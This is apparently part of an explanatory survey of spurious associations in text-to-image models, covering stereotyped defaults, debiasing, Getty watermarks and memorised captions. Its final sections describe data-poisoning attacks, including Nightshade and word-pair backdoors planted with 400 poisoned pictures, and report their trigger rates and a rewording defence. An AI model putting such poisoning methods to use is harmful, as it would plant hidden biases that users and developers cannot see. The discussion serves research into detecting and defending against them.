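| SANA 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Z-image | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
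| Qwen-Image | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Show-o2 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| BAGEL | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The rule test uses simple symbolic pictures so that cluttered scenes and hard-to-draw objects matter less. Its 198 prompts cover 33 rules, each in one or two ordinary versions and four or five altered ones, such as gravity that pulls left, right or up. The models averaged 0.38 on the ordinary rules and 0.33 on the altered ones. A model that relied on the usual outcome should do well on the ordinary rules and worse on the altered ones. These models did poorly on the ordinary rules, and for most of them altering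 the rules made little difference. The test therefore mainly shows a general weakness at applying rules, with little sign of a shortcut.

For the pair test, the researchers took 100 rare pairs, such as iced coke in a tea cup, from a collection by Zhao and colleagues and used Gemini to create a common counterpart for each. The average score fell from 0.97 on common pairs to 0.85 on rare ones. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning about rules is a bigger obstacle than combining unusual things, and the absolute scores support this. But the average drop, which is a better sign of a shortcut, was larger for the pairs (0.12) than for the rules (0.05).

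The high scores on rare pairs may also reflect progress since the 2023 models. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier results, because Gemini wrote new prompts and the judge gave half marks to partly correct pictures.

In the noun test, the researchers replaced the name of the target object or attribute in the stated-outcome prompts with a descriptive phrase and kept the altered law the same. Similarly, someone could replace "a duck" with "a plump bird with a flat bill and webbed feet" in a prompt for a duck on a dry lawn. If the word "duck" makes the model draw a pond, the description should produce more dry lawns.

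This is the most direct of the three tests for a shortcut tied to a word, because only the wording changes and the requested picture stays the same. The other two require the model to draw a different picture under the altered condition, and that picture may be harder to draw for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

All ten models scored higher with descriptions. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, 0.09, followed by Z-image and Show-o2 with 0.05 each. Six of the gains were 0.01 or 0.02, about as much as a model's score varies between random seeds. Still, it is unlikely that all ten models improved by chance alone.

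The gains still may not come from removing the noun. A description spells out visual details that a noun leaves implicit, and it takes up more of the prompt, so it may get more attention. A useful control would keep the noun and add the description. If that helped just as much, the extra detail would be the likely cause.

Small gains don't rule out a strong association either. A good text encoder may give "a plump bird with a flat bill and webbed feet" nearly the same vector as "duck", and the model would then draw the pond for the description too. The test can detect an association with a particular word but may miss one with the concept.

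Lei and colleagues claim that diffusion models have shallow associations tied to words, while unified models have deeper ones that survive rewording. Their table doesn't support such a clear division. SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image, which they class as diffusion models, gained 0.01 and 0.02, while the unified Show-o2 gained 0.05. Most of the unified models also generate images by diffusion, so the comparison doesn't separate diffusion from other methods.

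### What happens inside the model

Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, looked for signs of impossible requests inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They made small changes to the latent code, the compressed numbers from which the model produces a picture, and found which direction of change altered the picture most. They then measured how quickly this direction turned between neighbouring codes, which they call local complexity, and how much fine detail changed with a step in that direction.

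The two measurements tended to rise together for ordinary prompts, but less so for impossible ones, such as a chicken with teeth or a penguin flying high in the sky. Their rank correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.08 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 0.45 to 0.27 in FLUX.1. Liang and colleagues interpret this as the model using its complexity to reconcile conflicting demands instead of to produce visible detail.

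The correlations show that the two groups of pictures differ by enough to be useful. When a picture from an impossible prompt was paired at random with an ordinary one, the ratio of the two measurements was higher for the impossible one about 82% of the time. But the impossibility may not have caused the difference. The prompts were meant to differ only in the contradiction, but the published examples also differ in setting and style. The ordinary fish swims in a river, while the impossible one walks in a desert. The toothed chicken is a scientific illustration, while the ordinary one is a photograph.

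To support a causal claim, Liang and colleagues compare Stable Diffusion 3.5 with Turbo, a version trained further to need fewer steps. The correlation fell by 54% in Turbo and by 80% in the original. This shows that training affects the measurement, but not that the geometry causes bad pictures. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that definitive proof would require retraining a model with its curvature constrained.

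The measurement also depends on the impossible thing appearing in the picture. When the prompt asked for water flowing upwards, the models often drew an ordinary scene whose geometry looked normal, so the measurement can't detect this override failure.

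## Stereotypes as defaults and as override failures

Web collections contain captioned photographs of female mechanics, so if a model draws only male mechanics, the cause isn't a complete lack of counterexamples. Researchers have also measured social stereotypes better than any other correlation between prompts and pictures, partly because Stable Diffusion's training data is public. The model learned from LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures, so anyone can compare the pictures it generates with those it was trained on.

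### Engineers in the captions and in the pictures

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made this comparison for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they sampled 500 LAION images whose captions mentioned it, and generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used CLIP to classify the faces in both sets as women or men. In a check on 200 pictures, 98% of CLIP's labels matched the majority of human raters.

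If women make up G% of the generated pictures and T% of the training pictures, the amplification is:

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

The measure is positive when the generated pictures are further from an even gender split than the training pictures. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points from an even split, so the measure is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, so the model seemed to exaggerate the imbalance in its training data considerably.

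Most of this gap came from differences between the captions and the prompts. The prompts never named a gender, but 59.5% of the captions did, and people seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions named it for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. For engineers, women appeared in 40% of the pictures whose captions named a gender and in 10% of the rest, the same percentage as in the model's pictures.

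The model will probably follow the second figure, because it learns from whole captions, not the word "engineer" alone. If people write "female engineer" under pictures of women and plain "engineer" under pictures of men, a model that fits the data perfectly will draw men for "engineer".

| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
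| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions used as the prompts, without gender words | 2.05 |

With the closest matching of captions to prompts, about a third of the apparent amplification remained. The 0.68 points in the fifth row understate the model's amplification, because a caption that names a gender leaves little room for it. The generated picture showed the right gender for 98.41% of such captions. The 2.05 points are a better estimate of what the model adds when it receives text like its training captions.

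The amplification that remained after matching varied with the prompt's wording, and was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Attorneys were mostly men in portrait photos and mostly women "at work". The average also leaves out occupations whose majority gender differed between the training and generated images. Dentists, authors and three other occupations switched under every prompt. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the text encoder's contribution, and they did not vary guidance, which could produce some amplification by itself.

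A user who types "engineer" gets few pictures of women, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause, since rewriting the training captions might change the default without adding new pictures.

### Predicting defaults from the training data

*Fair Diffusion* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's gender ratio was close to LAION's for "coach" but not for "firefighter". Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested the relationship on a much larger scale in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They trained a classifier to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a smaller version of the collection. For each of a few thousand words for people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women among pictures that showed only women or only men. They then generated 100 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4.

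A straight line fitted to the training shares explained 64% of the variation in the first model's output and 63% in the second's. These percentages don't measure amplification, because the line would still fit perfectly if a model exaggerated every imbalance by the same factor. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the remaining variation comes from indirect associations between words, nonlinear effects, or amplification by the model. They counted captions whether or not the captions named a gender, so the mismatch between captions and prompts may also account for some of it.

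The word "person" also has a default. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, took captions that mentioned a person, replaced the word with "woman" or "man", and generated images from all three captions with the same starting noise. In three versions of Stable Diffusion, the "person" image was on average closer to the "man" image than to the "woman" image. The gap was consistent but small. In version 1.4, the CLIP similarity was 0.808 for "man" and 0.794 for "woman". Objects that the prompt did not mention also changed with the gender, including the musical instrument in one example.

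### Requests for and against the stereotype

These measurements all concern defaults, which are weak evidence of a shortcut. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tests what happens when the prompt states the attribute. It has 1,831 scenes with three prompts each. In one scene, the neutral prompt is "A person sprinting on a track field", the stereotype prompt specifies a Black person, and the anti-stereotype prompt specifies a White person.

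The stereotypes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentence pairs that people wrote to test language models. The language model GPT-5.4-mini turned these pairs into 4,705 candidate scenes. Qwen-Image then made three pictures for every prompt, and two judge models rated from 0 to 5 how strongly each picture showed the stereotype. From the ratings of the neutral (sₙ), stereotype (sₛ) and anti-stereotype (sₐ) pictures, the researchers calculated how far the neutral picture leaned towards the stereotype:

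lean = |sₙ − sₐ| − |sₙ − sₛ|

For example, ratings of 4, 5 and 1 give 3 − 1 = 2. The researchers kept a scene if either judge's ratings gave it a positive average lean over the three sets of pictures.

Because of this rule, the benchmark cannot show how common stereotyped defaults are. Before selection, only about a third of the scenes leaned towards the stereotype, according to Qwen3-VL, one of the judges. The rule also lets in some scenes whose three pictures lean the same way by chance. To check this, Dai and colleagues generated new pictures for 300 of the scenes they had kept and 300 they had rejected. In the new pictures, 61.2% of the kept scenes leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 8.7% of the rejected ones. The same judge had originally found a lean in 86.6% of those kept scenes, so most of the defaults were real but some were due to chance.

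On the benchmark's neutral prompts, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52.5% of pictures and the anti-stereotype in 5.4%. The judge classified the remaining 42% as neither. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the shares were 37.0% and 3.5%. The researchers used these same pictures to select the scenes, so the stereotype shares are probably somewhat high.

The table groups the scenes by how many of their three neutral pictures showed the stereotype. The last column gives the share of anti-stereotype requests that produced the stereotype instead.

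| Model | Neutral pictures with stereotype | Scenes | Stereotype request succeeds | Anti-stereotype request succeeds | Stereotype drawn instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | none | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image | one or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | all three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | none | 788 | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | one or two | 414 | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
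| Stable Diffusion 3 | all three | 614 | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

Dai and colleagues emphasise the gap in success rate between requests for the stereotype and requests against it, which for Qwen-Image reaches 44 points where the default is strongest. Much of this gap is unsurprising, because a model that draws the stereotype without being asked will nearly always draw it when asked. Requests against the stereotype did not become less successful as the default grew stronger, and they succeeded least often where there was no default.

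The last column is better evidence of override failures. Two thirds of Qwen-Image's failed anti-stereotype pictures showed the stereotype where the default was strongest, compared with fewer than one in twenty where there was no default. Most of the failures without a default showed neither attribute. The pattern also appeared in new pictures and when GPT-5.4 was the judge, with 32.3% and 22.6% respectively showing the stereotype where the default was strongest.

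Some attributes are hard to draw or recognise, which complicates the comparison. For sexual orientation, disability, nationality and socioeconomic status, both requests in a scene succeeded at most 12% of the time. This difficulty probably leaves such scenes with few visible defaults and few visible reversals. Excluding them hardly changed the results for Qwen-Image's strongest defaults, where the two success rates became 97.3% and 54.2%.

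An anti-stereotype request can also be inherently harder to draw. For example, one scene contrasts a smart chess player with a dumb one, and it isn't obvious what a dumb chess player looks like. A stricter test would request the same attribute in a scene without the default. The clearest case in the benchmark doesn't require this test, because Qwen-Image has no general difficulty drawing women. It drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it still drew a man in every sampled picture when the prompt asked for "a woman mover".

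By contrast, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right gender for 98.41% of gendered training captions. Those captions described pictures in LAION, whereas many of the benchmark's scenes may be rare in the training data. The captions also gave other clues to gender, such as clothing.

The judges' ratings may also reflect stereotypes. One anti-stereotype picture showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. Human raters gave it an average of 0.42 for showing the stereotype, but both judges gave it 4, apparently because they associated the trophies with men. Overall, the judges' ratings correlated fairly well with the average of twelve human raters (0.76 and 0.78). Agreement was weaker for attributes that are hard to see, and the human raters were student volunteers from the researchers' group.

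### Closed models on neutral prompts

GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 also have stereotyped defaults. Their neutral pictures received average ratings of 3.49 and 3.16 for showing the stereotype, compared with 3.39 for Qwen-Image and 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3. In one example, all four models drew a white couple for a prompt about a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony.

Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the neutral requests, including 44.0% of those about race. Its average therefore covers a different set of scenes, and might have been higher or lower if the missing scenes had been included.

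Dai and colleagues tested explicit requests only on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, so they have no evidence about override failures in the two closed models. The results on neutral prompts are a poor substitute, because a model could follow prompts very well and still draw the stereotype whenever the prompt leaves the choice open. GPT Image 2, for example, had the strongest defaults of the four models but matched the neutral prompt in 99.6% of its pictures.

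### When a stereotyped default is a shortcut

The link between movers and men is spurious even if most movers are men, but a model that draws men by default has not necessarily learned a shortcut. When prompted for the anti-stereotype in the scenes with the strongest defaults, Qwen-Image still drew it in about half of the pictures.

A claim that a model's default mirrors the world should be checked at each step from the world to the generated picture. The training pictures may not match the world. In LAION-400M, people the classifier labelled Middle Eastern made up about three times their usual share of the pictures with crime-related words in their captions. That figure reflects what people publish with such captions, not who commits crimes. The captions can distort the default further, as they did for engineers.

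The accuracy of a default does not determine whether it is objectionable. Wu and colleagues point out that an association between women and dresses may not be a problem, while one between women and kitchens might be. Their method flags both and leaves people to judge whether either is a problem.

A supposedly neutral prompt can also contain hints. A language model examined 300 of the candidate scenes for IMPLICIT-Bench and found that only 37% of the neutral prompts were free of cues towards either attribute. In the others, the image model may have responded to a cue in the prompt. The results also varied with the scene. For 246 subjects that a model could draw alone, Stable Diffusion 3 drew one of the two attributes in 33.3% of pictures with the original scene, 24.5% with a plain "A photo of" prompt, and 19.6% with a different scene. The default measured for a word such as "mover" in one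 template is therefore weak evidence about that word in other prompts.

### Rewriting prompts and steering text vectors

Dai and colleagues tested two ways to weaken Qwen-Image's defaults without retraining it. One was prompt rewriting, in which Qwen3-VL rewords the prompt to make the picture less stereotypical. When told which stereotype to avoid, Qwen3-VL rewrote a prompt for a mover as "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender."

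Embedding steering changes the vectors that the text encoder produces. It takes the vectors for an anti-stereotype text, such as "A woman mover helping with relocation", and subtracts those for the matching stereotype text. The difference, d, gives a direction from one attribute to the other. The program adds it to the neutral prompt's vectors e, with a strength α that the researchers set to 2:

e + α · d

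A method could reduce the stereotype simply by drawing something else, so the score also requires the picture to match the neutral prompt:

S = 100 × the average of Y · (1 − b/5)

Here b is the judge's stereotype rating, and Y is 1 if the picture matches the prompt and 0 otherwise. The unmodified model scored 27.4.

| Information about the stereotype | Change in S, rewriting | Change in S, steering with the two explicit prompts |
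|---|---|---|
| Known for this prompt | +8.6 | +9.5 |
| Retrieved from the full list | +2.9 | +0.5 |
| Retrieved, with the right entry removed | −1.2 | −4.0 |
| None | −0.8 | not applicable |

Both methods worked best when they received the stereotype recorded for that prompt. When a program had to find the stereotype in a list, it found the right entry for 40% of prompts. The gain from rewriting was then roughly the weighted average of the results with right and wrong entries (0.4 × 8.6 − 0.6 × 1.2 ≈ 2.7). A stereotype from a similar prompt was little help. For a long-serving army commander, the relevant contrast was between intimidating and kind, but retrieval without the right entry returned a contrast between smart and scruffy clothes.

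Steering lowered the average stereotype rating from 3.39 to 1.99, but it also lowered the share of pictures that matched the prompt from 87.5% to 67.5%. Rewriting lowered the rating only to 2.60, but 80.4% of pictures still matched the prompt.

These gains are uncertain even when the stereotype is known, because Qwen3-VL both rewrote the prompts and scored the pictures. When InternVL3, a judge model not used to build the benchmark, rated pictures for 297 of the scenes, the methods still reduced the stereotype ratings, but none significantly improved S. InternVL3's ratings matched people's less closely than Qwen3-VL's did, so they aren't conclusive either. The score also doesn't measure balance, since a model that drew every mover as a woman could get a perfect score. And these tests used only neutral prompts, so they don't show whether either method would help a user who asks for a woman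 mover and gets a man.

### Bias that returns with a pink hat

Some debiasing methods target one known bias, such as the gender of people in a given occupation. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2026) tests whether these methods still work when the prompt includes another detail. Its main example is "an assistant wearing a pink hat". Balancing the genders for "assistant" does not address whatever the model associates with "pink hat".

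They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three existing remedies and their own, called CBC, on prompts that did and did not mention clothing or accessories. SelfDisc edits the model's internal features, DGDebias steers sampling towards a chosen gender ratio, and FairQueue adds learned vectors to the prompt. The table shows fairness discrepancy, a measure of gender imbalance for which 0 is best.

| Method | CEO, plain | CEO, with details | Mechanic, plain | Mechanic, with details | Average, plain | Average, with details |
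|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SelfDisc | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| DGDebias | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CBC | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For CEOs, DGDebias nearly removed the imbalance on plain prompts, but adding details to the prompt brought much of it back. SelfDisc showed a similar but smaller effect for CEOs and mechanics. The averages don't support a general rule, because SelfDisc and DGDebias did little even for plain prompts and so had little improvement to lose. FairQueue stayed balanced with added details, but its pictures often lacked recognisable signs of the occupation. Its score for matching the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.33 on plain prompts, compared with 0.74 for the unmodified model.

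The effect of a detail depended on the occupation. A scarf made the imbalance much larger for assistants, while a briefcase reduced it for secretaries. Blue hats increased it for physicians, which Li and colleagues attribute to surgical caps. If the training pictures of people in scarves mostly show women, drawing more women lowers the loss by matching the data, as the imbalance for plain "engineer" did.

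CBC starts by removing the part of a word's vector c that points in the same direction as a gender vector s, such as the one for "woman":

c* = c − (⟨c, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩) · s

The angle brackets denote the inner product, so c* has no component along s. During sampling, the program then checks whether the emerging picture leans towards one gender and, if so, adds back some of the component associated with the other.

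Removing the "woman" component from any one of the words "assistant", "pink" or "hat" barely changed the picture, but removing it from the whole phrase "an assistant" or "a pink hat" produced a man. Li and colleagues link this to information leaking between neighbouring words. Removing the component from both phrases at once produced a hat and no person, because the vector for "woman" also represents being human.

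Balancing gender also does not remove the other associations in the prompt. Assistants in pink hats often appeared outdoors among grass and trees, probably because few training pictures show pink hats in offices. People carrying briefcases wore suits with every method the researchers used.

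## Phrases tied to one mark or picture: watermarks, memorised captions and planted triggers

Some phrases bring in something fixed, such as a company's watermark, unlike the grass and trees around an assistant in a pink hat, which differ from picture to picture. Getty Images, a picture agency, and its subsidiary iStock print their names across the pictures on their websites. From August 2022, users of Stable Diffusion found copies of these watermarks, often distorted, in pictures the model generated. Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind the model, and the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records which versions produced the watermarks and what prompts people had typed.

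### Watermarks by model version

Getty had to prove only that each version had produced at least one picture with a Getty watermark for a user in the United Kingdom, so the evidence is much better on whether watermarks appeared than on how often they did.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Marks in Getty's own tests | Marks in pictures by ordinary users | Judge's finding for UK users |
|---|---|---|---|
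| 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | Getty and iStock | iStock | Getty and iStock |
| 2.0, 2.1 | Getty | Getty (2.1) | Getty |
| XL | Getty, one picture | None after release | None |
| 1.6 | Getty, three pictures | None | None |

Prompts designed to produce a watermark failed in all 2,600 attempts with XL and 1.6. The four pictures in the table came from separate tests that used Getty's own captions, a reworded caption and a prompt that named Getty.

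Changes in the training data probably explain much of the difference between versions. There is no sign that anyone removed watermarked pictures before training version 1.1. Version 1.2 continued training from 1.1, with a filter that excluded any picture it rated more than 50% likely to have a watermark, yet the model still produced watermarks. The filter probably missed some watermarked pictures, and version 1.2 may also have kept what 1.1 had learned.

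Stability's staff discussed the problem in internal messages while developing XL. In February 2023, one of them wrote that watermarks were in half of the data. In March, another reported that an early version of XL drew a watermark in every other picture, but had yet to see one from the next version. The company was removing watermarked pictures from the training data at the time, and the judge concluded that this had solved the problem in ordinary use. The removal may have had a side effect, as staff also complained of furniture appearing at random, and one suspected a connection with what he called the "watermark killer".

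Getty won only in part. The judge, Joanna Smith, found that some of the watermarks from versions 1 and 2 infringed its trade marks, but described her findings as "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She rejected the claim that the model is itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, because the model does not store them. Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement* reports that this copyright point has gone to the Court of Appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* also describes an appeal about copyright. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026), dated 23 November, still refers to the appeal as current.

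### "Vector art" and "news photo"

Users soon noticed that certain phrases produced watermarks. In August 2022, a user asked for "vector art" of a factory and got four pictures, one with a clear iStock watermark and another with what looked like one. In September, someone wrote to Stability's chief executive that prompts with this phrase very frequently produced a repeated iStock watermark.

For the lawsuit, Getty's side attached such phrases to new subjects. "Vector art spaceship" produced iStock watermarks in versions 1.2 to 1.4. "News photo", in prompts such as "Obama, news photo", produced Getty watermarks in versions 1.2 to 2.1. Both links make sense, since iStock has many illustrations and Getty has many news photographs. But Getty did not analyse when the phrases made a difference, which would have required running the same prompts with and without them.

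Other prompts also produced watermarks. One user got Getty's watermark from version 2.1 with "photo of two girls hugging". Another asked for a Japanese temple garden and reported that about half of the pictures had something like Getty's watermark.

Watermarks seem to have been rare overall. Stability took 1,000 random prompts from a public collection and generated 4,000 pictures with each of versions 1.4, 2.1, XL and 1.6. None of the pictures had a watermark. If the prompts were representative, fewer than about 0.3% of prompts would produce a watermark in four attempts. Both technical experts in the case thought the test probably underestimated the true rate, because the collection leans towards artists' prompts. Even so, we would expect this contrast with the temple garden if the watermark is tied to particular kinds of prompt.

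### How a watermark becomes part of a phrase

The experts agreed that the model probably had to see the watermark on a diverse set of pictures with different captions. This fits how the loss works. Pictures captioned "news photo" show different people and places, but the watermark looks nearly the same each time, so a single rule that links the phrase to the mark reduces the error on all of them, including new ones from the same agency.

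The horse classifier used a source tag to recognise a horse. Here the link runs the other way, and the words produce the tag.

A phrase can produce a watermark in most of its pictures even if most of its training pictures had none. Stability admitted that LAION 2B-en, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures, included some 12.3 million items from Getty, or roughly half a percent. Suppose that 0.5% of all training pictures had Getty's watermark, but 20% of those with "news photo" in the caption did. (The 20% is invented, and not every Getty item necessarily had a watermark or remained after filtering.) The guidance formula used for the ducks then gives these shares:

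| Guidance w | "News photo" pictures with a watermark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 64% |
| 2 | 93% |

The increase is so steep because the watermark is 40 times as common with the phrase as it is overall, whereas water was less than five times as common with "duck". Like the duck figures, these show the direction of the effect and are not a forecast.

A watermark that appears when the prompt doesn't mention one is a default. Some users also tried to exclude watermarks with a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain. One reported that adding "watermark" or "text" usually worked, but others still got watermarks, including the user who asked for the temple garden. If those reports are accurate, the model sometimes drew a watermark despite an explicit request not to, which is much closer to an override failure.

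### Captions that bring back a whole picture

The experts noted that if the training data had contained many copies of a single watermarked picture, the model would have memorised the whole picture. It can learn the watermark separately only because the same watermark appears on many different pictures.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that diffusion models memorise individual training pictures and can reproduce them. According to the experts' summary in the High Court judgment, the study found that models memorised pictures with between 200 and 3,000 copies in the training data. The experts could not say whether a watermark needs a similar number of copies to be memorised. In 2025, they still considered duplication the most likely main cause of memorisation, whether the dataset contains copies or the training program shows the model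 the same picture repeatedly.

The caption can act as a key because of the loss. At the start of sampling, the caption is the only information about the picture, so the denoiser's best prediction is an average of the training pictures that fit the caption. For "a duck", this average is a blur of many ducks, and the starting noise helps determine which kind of duck appears.

Suppose a long caption appears 1,000 times with one photograph and ten times with others. The repeated photograph makes up 99% of the average from the first step. Nearly every starting noise will lead to the same picture, unlike the ducks, which vary.

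Specific captions make this more likely because few other pictures share them. Some of the Getty captions in the case give a person's name, the event, the place and the exact date. But a specific caption is not enough by itself. A photograph that appears once among two billion contributes almost nothing to the average loss, so memorising it would barely reduce that loss, whereas a thousand copies contribute a thousand times as much. The experts add that unusual pictures are more prone to memorisation because the network cannot easily represent them with patterns learned from other pictures.

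A model may also reproduce a memorised photograph from only part of its caption. If a rare name occurs only in the repeated caption, that name alone may be enough. One way to find such a trigger word is to remove or replace each word of the caption in turn and see when the photograph stops appearing.

Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, memorisation is usually a different failure from a shortcut, because memorising a caption and its picture helps only with that training picture. The watermark rule counts as a shortcut, since it would also help to predict news photographs that Getty has not yet published. A memorised picture also usually matches its prompt, because the prompt is its caption. It is a problem because the user wanted a new picture or because somebody else owns the old one.

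The two failures overlap if a memorised key also works in other prompts. If someone typed the rare name with a different setting and still got the old photograph, that would be an override failure. The model would have linked the name to everything in the photograph, including the background, but it would have learned that link from one picture instead of thousands.

### Links that an attacker plants

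The watermark reached the model by accident, but an attacker can deliberately create a similar link by adding picture-caption pairs to the training data. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions of this attack. In Nightshade, the doctored pictures look normal to a person, but training on them corrupts what the model draws for a chosen word.

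Nightshade needs relatively few doctored pictures because, to corrupt a word such as "dog", they only have to outweigh the ordinary pictures of dogs. Even a common word like this appears in only a small share of the captions in a large collection. Some other attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden link that stays inactive until a trigger appears in the prompt. The trigger can be as small as an emoji or an unusual character.

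Naseh and colleagues tied their backdoors to pairs of ordinary words. When both words appeared in a prompt, the model was meant to add an attribute the prompt didn't mention. For each pair, they fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion on 400 poisoned pictures. They also included ordinary pictures for each word alone, to discourage the model from responding to just one of them.

They then tested each model on 300 varied prompts, generating 20 pictures per prompt. The table gives the share of pictures with the chosen attribute, according to a judge model. The one-word columns are averages over the two words.

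| Word pair | Planted attribute | Both words, clean model | Both words, poisoned model | One word, clean model | One word, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| president, writing | yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 21.7% |
| Chinese, eating | old | 43.9% | 68.8% | 27.6% | 36.2% |
| professor, cinematic | female | 8.6% | 68.5% | 15.3% | 48.8% |
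| doctor, reading | dark-skinned | 18.2% | 80.8% | 13.2% | 32.6% |
| Einstein, writing | top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.6% | 9.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a four- to eightfold increase, which is about right for five of the six backdoors. For the sixth, "Chinese, eating", the share of old people in the pictures rose only 1.6-fold because it was already high. The judge model seems reliable enough for these comparisons. On 500 pictures per attribute, its labels matched people's 97.6% of the time for skin colour and 90.4% of the time for the top hat.

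For prompts with neither word, the share rose by less than two points. The models' scores for matching the prompt also hardly changed. A picture of a dark-skinned doctor reading a chart fits a prompt for a doctor reading a chart, so no single picture would reveal the attack. Naseh and colleagues point out that the same method could make pictures of some professions more representative.

The test doesn't measure whether these planted defaults would override an explicit request, so a user who asked for a president with a full head of hair might still get one.

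The models varied widely in how well they learned to respond only to both words together. One word alone barely increased how often the yellow wall or Einstein's top hat appeared. But a single word from the professor pair raised the share of women by more than 33 percentage points on average, over half the effect of both words together. The averages don't show which word was responsible. If "professor" occurs mostly with women in the added pictures, the model can fit many of them by associating that word alone with women, and it has to learn from the ordinary pictures not to do so when the other word is missing.

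This leakage could help someone looking for a backdoor. Pairing 1,000 nouns with 1,000 verbs or adjectives gives a million combinations to test, which is why Naseh and colleagues consider word pairs so hard to detect. Testing the 2,000 words separately would be much easier and might expose the professor pair, though probably not the top hat. The tester would also need a clean model for comparison, because many attributes have strong defaults even without an attack.

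For the doctor and Einstein pairs, the researchers mixed the 400 poisoned pictures into training sets of up to 200,000 pictures. The bias remained well above the clean model's even when the poisoned pictures made up only 0.2% of the total. Further fine-tuning on up to 50,000 clean pictures weakened the bias but did not remove it.

All of these tests involved fine-tuning a finished model. They are good evidence about what can happen when someone adapts a model with data from an untrusted source, but weaker evidence about an attacker who posts 400 pictures online and hopes a developer will collect them. Those pictures would make up only 0.00002% of a collection of two billion.

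### Rewording the prompt

A possible defence is to reword every prompt slightly before it reaches the model. This should work well against a trigger that depends on one odd character, because rewording will probably remove it. It should work less well against a trigger made of ordinary words that the user needs, since a reworded request for a doctor reading a chart will still describe a doctor reading.

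Besides the varied prompts, Naseh and colleagues tested each backdoor on one short prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor reading a book", with 1,000 different starting noises. Their results give some idea of how much the wording matters.

| Planted attribute | One short prompt | 300 varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bald president with a red tie | 88.6% | 64.6% |
| Old Chinese person | 100% | 68.8% |
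| Female professor | 99.4% | 68.5% |
| Dark-skinned doctor | 100% | 80.8% |
| Einstein in a top hat | 74.3% | 47.4% |

The bias fell by 19 to 31 points with the varied prompts but stayed far above the clean model's level, so the models had learned something broader than a fixed sentence. The varied prompts were also longer and more complex, which may explain part of the drop. They all still contained both trigger words, so it is unclear whether "physician" would work as well as "doctor". It might, because a text encoder gives the two words similar vectors.

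The Getty case includes a similar test with a link that nobody planted. Farid, one of the experts, had ChatGPT reword the Getty captions and used the results as prompts. The evidence included the following numbers of watermarked pictures:

| Version | Original captions | Reworded captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 9 |

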